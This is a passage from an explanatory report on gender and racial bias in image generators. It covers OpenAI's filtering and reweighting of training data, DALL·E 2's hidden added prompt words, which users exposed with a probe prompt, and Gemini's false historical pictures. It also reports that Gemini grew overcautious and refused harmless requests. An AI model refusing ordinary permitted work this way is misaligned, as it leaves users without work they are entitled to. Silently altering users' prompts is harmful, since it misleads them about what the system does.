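Leppälampi and colleagues could count smiles because their pictures of people at work varied more. DALL·E 3 drew 67% of women and 28% of men smiling, and Ideogram drew about 74% of women and 33% of men smiling. Part of this gap may come from the jobs, since women will smile more overall if a generator draws them mainly in caring and service work and people in those jobs smile more in photographs. The pictures that Weinmann and colleagues used didn't show jobs, so differences between jobs cannot explain their result.

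Real women also smile more than men in many kinds of photographs, including a century of American school yearbooks, so the models may be reproducing their data accurately, as with the engineers.

### Whether the pictures change what people believe

Stanford HAI's 2023 policy brief *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* warns that stereotyped pictures can lead to hostility, discrimination and violence. Testing this claim requires evidence about the people who see the pictures, which counts of generated pictures cannot provide.

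In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) studied more than a million ordinary images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, along with billions of words. According to *A Practical Guide to Avoiding Biased Communication in Reproductive Biology*, the study covered about 3,500 social categories, such as occupations, and found that gender bias was consistently more common in images than in text. Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that the growth of images online makes gender bias significantly worse.

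Leppälampi and colleagues also cite an earlier study of Google's image search, in which changing the proportion of women in the results shifted people's estimates of the real proportion. This is closer to what a generator might do, since a page of generated surgeons looks like a page of search results. But people may treat search results as evidence about the world and generated pictures as inventions.

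Glickman and Sharot ran experiments on how AI influences people, with 1,401 participants in total. In one, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They then saw the answer of the biased network described above and could change their own. When the two answers differed, participants switched about a third of the time.

More importantly, the participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, also changed. They called 49.9% of the sets sad before working with the network, an average of 56.3% while working with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. They had learned the network's bias, whereas people who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

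The researchers report that a widely used text-to-image system also made people's judgements more biased. The experiment with faces shows how people could learn such bias, but the task made learning unusually easy because the faces were hard to judge in half a second and participants had reason to trust answers they knew came from an algorithm trained for the task. Someone who sees a generated surgeon in an advertisement has more time, other sources of information and no such reason to trust the image.

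Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them, and Weinmann and colleagues cite research in which users failed to recognize bias in generated pictures. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which people influenced by stereotyped pictures create and share more of them, and later models train on those pictures. Their own study measured only the pictures, so it does not show how strong this effect is.

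## How corrections to image generators failed

Some corrections intended to make image generators safer or their output more diverse caused new distortions. OpenAI found in 2022 that filtering sexual and violent pictures out of its training data made its models generate fewer images of women. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after the chatbot produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers.

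### A filter that removed more women than men

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company first used classifiers to find and delete violent and sexual pictures. Because the company set the classifiers to miss as few of these as possible, most of the pictures they deleted did not break its rules. The deleted pictures made up about 5% of the data.

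To check the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version generated more men than women, and the second generated almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

OpenAI suggested two causes. More of the pictures of women might be sexualized, even if the data contained equal numbers of women and men. The classifiers might also be biased, for example by flagging harmless pictures of women more often than those of men.

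The word counts do not fully explain the "ceo" pictures. If women appeared in half of the pictures before filtering, their share afterwards would be 0.86/(0.86 + 0.94), or 47.8%, a drop of only 2.2 percentage points. The filter may have removed women from business pictures at a higher rate, or the model may have amplified a small shift. OpenAI does not say how many "ceo" pictures it looked at.

The company corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more influence during training. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture *x* came from the full data or the filtered data, and calculated a weight:

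$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{full} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the full data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it counts as much as four pictures with a weight of 1. In the example with equal numbers of women and men, each remaining picture of a woman would need 1.09 times (0.94/0.86) the weight of a picture of a man.

Reweighting the filtered data works only if the classifier is fairly crude. Every picture in that data passed the filter, so a perfect classifier would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. A cruder one recognizes broad categories, such as pictures of women, and gives more weight to the categories from which the filter removed the most pictures.

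After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI had a clear target, the proportions before filtering, whereas oversampling the liver data changed the share of women who were ill. But the reweighting removed only the bias the filter had added, so a model that matched the original data would still draw mostly male chief executives.

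OpenAI found a bias against drawing women in test models and reweighted DALL·E 2's training data. For the next version, it also loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones, partly to reduce this bias, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

### Hidden words in users' prompts

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a second correction, this time for biases that came from the training data itself. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the technique applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". After the change, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

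The announcement did not explain the technique, but users soon worked it out. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", and DALL·E 2 drew a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reported that a similar prompt produced a woman with a sign that read "FEMALE". The software had apparently added a word to the end of each prompt, and the model had drawn it on the sign.

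An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to such prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". This weighting avoids using one country's workforce as the standard, but it doesn't account for where the user lives. About six in ten people in the world live in Asia, so a user in Finland or Nigeria would get mostly Asian firefighters.

OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts before sending them to its image model, DALL·E 3. The people in early users' pictures had been mainly white, young and female, so OpenAI told ChatGPT to describe more diverse people. Early versions of this correction sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human traits to nonhuman things.

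In the released version, new instructions for ChatGPT raised its score on OpenAI's test of ideal prompt rewriting from 60.8 to 64.0. Having a second model rewrite the prompt again would have raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI left out that step, partly to keep the system fast.

The rewriting did not ensure that women appeared. Leppälampi and colleagues found that in pictures from spring 2024, women made up only 47% of the people DALL·E 3 drew in occupations where over 90% of Finnish workers are women.

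### Gemini's false history

Google launched image generation in Gemini, the chatbot formerly called Bard, at the start of February 2024. Later that month, users shared pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Many also complained that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

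The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for Google's search business, apologized and gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

- **Diversity in the wrong places.** Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably do not want only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
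- **Too much caution.** Over time, the model became more cautious than Google intended. It treated harmless prompts as sensitive and refused to answer them.

Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group, and that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that. He did not explain how Google had tuned the system. Hidden words like those in DALL·E 2 could have produced the false pictures, but he did not confirm that Google used them.

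Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to include Gemini in their tests for *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, but the feature was still unavailable. Google's image models were generating images of people again by January 2026, when Balestrio (2026) tested one of them for *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*.

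### Why one rule cannot suit every prompt

The prompt "a doctor" leaves the person's sex and race open, while "George Washington" determines both. "A US senator in the 1800s" almost determines both, because no woman sat in the Senate until 1922 and nearly all the senators were white. Two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, served in the 1870s.

Suppose an image generator gives every person it draws an even chance of being a woman. This is defensible for pictures of doctors. But if a user asks for a picture of four senators from the 1800s, 15 of every 16 results will include at least one woman, and half of the generator's pictures of George Washington will show a woman.

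A developer can add exceptions to a correction, but the software then has to determine how much each prompt leaves unspecified. It will produce a historically inaccurate picture if it misses a historical prompt, and it will revert to the old stereotype if it treats an ordinary prompt as historical.

Wan and colleagues measured how much a blanket request for diversity harms accuracy. They used 756 groups of people from real historical events, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States, and had GPT-4o label each group's race or sex from Wikipedia articles. They asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to draw each group with and without the request, and used software to classify the faces into seven racial groups or two sexes. The table shows DALL·E 3's results for race. The ranges cover two wordings of the request.

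| Prompt | Racial groups correctly present or absent | Extra racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No request for diversity | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Request for diversity | 56.4% to 56.6% | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Request for diversity plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% to 69.5% | 1.0 |

The request for diversity made the pictures less accurate, but they were often inaccurate even without it. Some of these errors may come from the face classifier or from OpenAI's rewriting of prompts.

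Wan and colleagues also report that asking DALL·E 3 for diversity widened the gap between the diversity in its images and the real level by 182%. This figure is an average of four results, with increases of 50% and 63% for race but over 300% for sex. The figures for race are a better guide, because the starting gap for sex was small and one set of DALL·E 3's results for sex matches Stable Diffusion's to two decimal places on all four measures, which suggests a copying error.

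The last row of the table shows a possible remedy. A language model looked up on Wikipedia who took part in the event and added those facts to the prompt before the image was generated. The resulting pictures were more accurate than those made without any request for diversity. The test favours this method, though, because the correct answers also came from Wikipedia.

Looking up the facts is harder when a prompt is vague. For *Synthetic History* (2025), De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić generated 30,000 pictures from prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". That prompt names no country, so people of many ethnicities would be correct. They had to use a language model's estimates of who was plausible, and those estimates could also be wrong.

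All three open models tested failed to match the estimates. They also drew headphones in images of the 18th century and a laptop in an image of the 1930s. None of the prompts asked for diversity, so a model can get history wrong even without a correction for diversity.

### Two criticisms

One criticism is that Google's correction was itself discriminatory or false. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described pictures that often downplayed or even left out white people. If Gemini drew a Black family on request but refused to draw a white one, it treated the two requests unequally, whatever Google intended. Historically false pictures also do harm. The Nazis persecuted Black people, so pictures of Black soldiers in their army obscure who the perpetrators and victims were.

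Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that without transparency, the public could not easily judge how much bias DALL·E 2 had inherited from its training data.

Critics on the other side argue that leaving the default alone is also a choice. Balestrio argues that when a user asks for "a person", the picture is a statement about who counts as a normal person. The DALL·E 2 filter supports part of this argument. OpenAI did not intend to change how often women appeared, but its decision about which pictures to delete did change it. A developer that releases a model unchanged, knowing that it draws almost only male chief executives, has accepted that result.

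The two criticisms mostly concern different prompts, so a developer can vary the doctors, depict the senators accurately and draw a white veterinarian on request without going against either criticism. People will still disagree about which mix of doctors the pictures should show.

Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford raised a different objection to OpenAI's hidden words. She called them "a sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased without changing the culture that had produced the training data. The hidden words did leave the data unchanged, but they could still change the picture a user got when asking for a firefighter.

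By April 2024, Baum and Villasenor had concluded in *Rendering misrepresentation* that recent corrections had backfired, with some systems still failing to show diverse people and others adding diversity where it did not belong.

### What developers report now

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives the most detailed recent figures, comparing GPT-4o's built-in image generator with DALL·E 3. The first three rows of the table cover prompts for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person".

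| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women | 14% | 21% |
| Share of white people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced both sexes in 20 attempts | 35% | 46% |
| Match with expected traits, for prompts such as "the founding fathers" | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o improved on every measure, including historical accuracy, so diversity and accuracy can rise together. But for 54% of the prompts, it drew the same sex in all 20 pictures. A model that drew women 14% of the time would include at least one woman in about 95% of sets of 20 pictures, so the skew for most of these prompts was probably stronger than that.

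OpenAI says no single balance of sex or race is correct. It planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, and eventually to adapt images to each user's location. Adapting to location would address the weakness of using the world's population as the standard.

OpenAI published less information about its next two major releases. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, concentrate on blocking harmful pictures, such as sexual or violent ones. Neither reports how often the models draw women or people of different races, so outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether the improvements in GPT-4o continued.

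Google publishes no such figures for its recent models either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) advertise "historically accurate scenes", but neither gives a test result for historical pictures of people. Both list "dataset filtering" among the safety measures, but neither says whether Google checked its filters for removing more women than men. The companies may run such tests without publishing the results.

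An outside test suggests that image generators still have strong racial and gender defaults. In January 2026, Balestrio gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", and generated 3,200 pictures. More than 96% of each model's pictures showed people who appeared white. Gemini generated mostly women, while OpenAI's model generated mostly men.

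The result does not prove that OpenAI's models had become less diverse since GPT-4o, because the prompts differed. Balestrio also used the developers' programming interfaces, which may lack corrections that apply in the chatbots. Both companies have since released newer models, and OpenAI scheduled DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 for retirement in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026).

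Users can also ask for less stereotyped pictures, but this can replace one default with another. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in which ChatGPT drew one picture for each of 11 jobs, and seven showed men. When the prompts also told it to avoid stereotypes, all 11 showed women, nine with similar short dark hair. With only one picture per job and prompt, the experiment cannot show how consistent either pattern is.
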